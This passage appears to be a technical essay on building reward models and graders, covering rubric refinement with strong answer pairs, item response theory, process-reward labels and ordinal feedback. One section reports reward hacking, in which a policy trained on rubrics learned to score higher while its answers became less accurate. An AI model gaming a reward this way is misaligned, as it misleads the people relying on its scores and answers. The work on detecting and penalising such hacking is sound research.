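A policy rarely writes excellent answers before training, so developers have to get them from stronger models. But a reward model trained on those answers may learn the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues tested this on health questions with pairwise reward models. The trained policy won 26.8% of comparisons against a fixed opponent when the reward model had learned from the policy's own answers, 22.4% when it had learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and 30.7% when it had learned from both. Using both sets did not, however, improve the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

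The researchers therefore used strong answers to improve a rubric instead. GPT-4.1 first wrote yes-or-no criteria from the question alone and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. It then read two answers and revised the rubric to tell them apart. In the longer version, the revised rubric scores a pool of answers, the top two become the next pair, and the process repeats. During training, a smaller model checks each answer from the model being trained against the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

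In one example, a girl has signs of a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis and each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric, but only one recommended an urgent scan to confirm it. After GPT-4.1 added a criterion for the scan and made other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. In the ticket problem, comparing the two derived solutions could similarly produce the criterion "checks the price against the discount".

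The researchers used each version of the rubric to train Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 compared the results with answers from Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models of the time:

| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
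| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| After one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| After one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| After four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| After four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The fairest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because both use the same number of revisions. The great pair did better by 3.3 points on general questions and 4.1 on health. The gains from four pairs may come partly from the extra revisions. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubric or one revised using a single pair peaked early and then declined, while those trained with a rubric revised using four diverse pairs kept their gains for much longer.

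GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases. The HealthBench scores, a useful check, also rose except after the good pair. Strong answers also helped without a grader, since a policy that imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers won 35.9% of the general comparisons, more than the policy trained after one good pair.

To see where the rubrics had improved, the researchers measured how often each rubric's choice between two answers matched GPT-4.1's. With pairs from the stronger Qwen model, agreement was 40.3% for the initial rubric, 42.2% after one good pair and 45.8% after one great pair. With pairs from the weaker model, it was 66.2%, 67.9% and 66.7%. So the great pair helped mainly with the stronger model's answers, and the good pair helped slightly more with the weaker model's.

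All the figures for strong answers are below 50% because the researchers counted ties as mistakes. A rubric could therefore score higher just by producing fewer ties. If the initial rubric tied 11% of the strong pairs, breaking those ties at random would raise agreement by 5.5 points, as much as the great pair did. Accuracy on strong answers also cannot be the whole explanation for better policies, because four diverse pairs produced a better policy than four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers (47.9% against 49.2%).

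### Errors for the pass line, strong pairs above it

These results do not show that a grader can learn from good answers alone, because each pair still contrasts a stronger answer with a weaker one. In the medical example, the weaker answer had left out the scan. The contrast had moved to a different part of the quality scale.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, helps to explain why that matters. If an answer has quality θ and a criterion has difficulty b, the chance that the answer meets the criterion is

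σ(a(θ − b))

where a measures how sharply the criterion separates answers. With a = 1, an easy criterion and a hard one give these chances:

| Quality of the two answers | Easy criterion (b = 0) | Hard criterion (b = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 38% and 62% | 2% and 5% |
| 3 and 4 | 95% and 98% | 38% and 62% |

The easy criterion helps tell weak answers apart, and the hard one does the same for strong answers. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used this model to turn rubric verdicts into a reward, instead of adding up points. Their policy scored 1.7 points higher on average than it did with the summed reward, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hard criteria in two of the four test sets.

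Flawed examples mainly teach easy criteria, such as whether the arithmetic is right, which help a grader set a pass line. Pairs of strong answers can supply the harder criteria for ranking answers above that line. The rubric changes in *Chasing the Tail* weakly fit this pattern. Good pairs accounted for 56.5% of new penalties and 67.2% of corrections of errors, while great pairs accounted for 55.0% of stricter standards of evidence. But penalties made up only 6.6% of all changes, so a rubric refined this way may contain few rules against bad content.

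Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why that could be a problem. In a different collection of rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% penalised faults. They trained a policy on medical questions with these rubrics and a strong grader, and had three leading models compare it with the original. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

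The researchers did not test whether more penalties would have prevented this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a more direct example of a missing penalty. Its researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and found that adding an unjustified high-risk test did not lower the score, because no criterion forbade it.

One way to fill such gaps is to look for faults in highly scored answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a model to compare answers that a reward model scored high during training with answers it scored low. The comparing model looks for serious flaws found only in the high-scoring answers and turns each into a penalty that a judge can check. These flawed answers are natural hard negatives, but they come from the top of the grader's scale.

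The best examples therefore depend on how good the policy is and how developers will use the scores. If the policy often makes mistakes, or best-of-N only has to find one correct number, separating passing answers from failing ones more accurately helps more than ranking the correct ones. If most answers already pass and the task is open-ended, pairs of strong answers become more useful. The grader still needs flawed examples in that case, because training may lead the policy to make new kinds of mistakes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) combines pass/fail scoring with comparisons for software agents. The main reward depends on whether the agent's code passes its tests, and a judge adjusts it slightly by comparing attempts that had the same result.

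### Steps that are correct but unhelpful

Some work is neither wrong nor good. In the PRM800K labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a neutral step had to be reasonable, correct and easy to check, and a positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. According to another part of the paper, labellers could also use the neutral label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. The step "20% of 12 is 2.40" could be neutral because it is true but makes no progress, or because it could mislead the solver into adding 2.40 to 12.

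The grader learned to predict all three labels, so the researchers could decide later how to treat neutral steps. Their choice made little difference. When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, the grader found a correct answer 78.2% of the time if neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% if they counted as bad, a gap of four problems. But the test checked only final answers, so preferring a clear solution to a rambling one didn't improve a grader's score. The researchers also didn't train a version without neutral steps.

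Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, made more use of the neutral label. Their process reward model, PathFinder-PRM, first predicts whether a step is mathematically valid and whether it is consistent with the question and earlier steps. It then uses both predictions to judge whether the step is correct and helpful. Steps from the ticket problem might have these labels:

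| Step | Valid mathematics | Consistent | Correct and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8p = 12, so p = 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20% of 12 is 2.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| So the full price is 12 + 2.40 = 14.40 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.8p = 12, so p = 16 | No | Yes | No |

A grader trained on only the last column would learn to treat the unhelpful step and the two errors alike. The researchers converted the neutral labels in PRM800K directly and had another language model classify the errors. They also added about 55,000 solutions from other data, for a total of about 400,000.

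PathFinder-PRM's average F1 score on ProcessBench was 69.5, compared with 67.6 for a version trained on the last column alone. On PRM800K data alone, the difference was only 0.3 points. The separate labels made the grader worse at spotting redundant steps and circular reasoning, a category of PRMBench where it scored 58.9, against 62.1 with the single label. This is surprising, since the neutral label might be expected to help a grader recognise redundant steps.

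When the graders guided another model's solutions, separating the two types of error raised average accuracy across six tests from 45.4% to 48.3%. Almost all of the gain came from two small competition sets, where it amounts to about six problems. Every version trained on the neutral steps, so the experiments test how to label mediocre steps but not whether a grader needs them.

Adding solutions from a weaker model seemed to help more. With about 50,000 of them, the ProcessBench score rose from 65.2 to 69.5, perhaps because they contained more common mistakes. With 200,000, the score fell to 68.75.

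### Doubtful labels are not mediocre answers

Labellers often disagree about mediocre work, but disagreement can also come from careless labelling. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the useful part of data with disputed labels. Their process reward model checks reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic methods label each step, and the researchers measure how far the methods agree on that step and on the 20 steps most similar to it. They sort the steps into four groups, according to whether agreement is high or low on each measure. They then select solutions so that each group supplies about a quarter of the steps.

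On a type of cell not in the training data, a grader trained on 100,000 solutions selected this way reached an F1 score of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for one trained on all 351,000. When a different model wrote the solutions, the full set gave a higher score, 70.6 compared with 69.7 for the best selected set.

The doubtful labels helped mainly when combined with reliable ones. Training only on steps where the methods disagreed gave poor results, but adding disputed steps that had reliable neighbours to the most reliable group improved performance on the new type of cell. This mix balances labels by how trustworthy they are, which is separate from how good the reasoning is, since every method can agree that a step is terrible. Still, the result suggests that a developer who discards every disputed example may lose some useful ones.

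### Has anyone tested the full range?

Developers sometimes collect finer judgments and then discard them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that people compared answers for Meta's Llama 3 on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers merged the top two levels and dropped the rest.

The pairwise loss can use all of them. As with the inconsistent rankings of CriticGPT's critiques, the best margin depends on the share of people who prefer each answer, and a graded label can supply that share directly. A tie means 50%, which gives a best margin of 0. "Slightly better" might mean 75%, which gives 1.10. Many yes-or-no labels from different people would give the same margin on average, but a single graded label is less noisy than a single yes-or-no label, so graded labels should help most when data are limited.

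In the paper's experiments, reward models trained on five levels of preference were more accurate than those trained on three, which were more accurate than those trained on two. Including some ties also helped when the number of pairs was held constant. This is good evidence for graded labels but weaker evidence for mediocre examples, because two terrible answers can tie as easily as two average ones.

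Finer verdicts can help even when they are no more accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared having prompted judges mark each rubric criterion true or false with having them score it from 0 to 10. Scoring produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, it produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though that judge's scores were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. Many of the differences between policies were small.

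Judges may also need practice with finer scales. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of AI agents that operate computers. The best judge scored about 90% on whether a run had succeeded, but only in the low sixties on how well the agent had done. Some drop is expected on a finer scale, but judges gave almost every run the top mark when rating whether the agent's actions served the user's request.

Few studies have tested the training mix directly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared reward models trained on high-contrast pairs with others trained on the same number of random pairs, and which worked better depended on the model and the dataset. But it measured contrast by how much the texts differed, not by how much better one answer was. None of the experiments here compared a grader trained on only terrible and excellent answers with one trained on the full range, keeping everything else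 equal.

*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) describes a medical reward model that uses the best answer, the worst answer and a random one from between them for each aspect of quality. Replacing the middle answers with more from the two ends would show whether the middle answers matter. The test would have to report accuracy separately for weak, middling and strong pairs, because an overall average could hide a gain at one end and a loss at the other.
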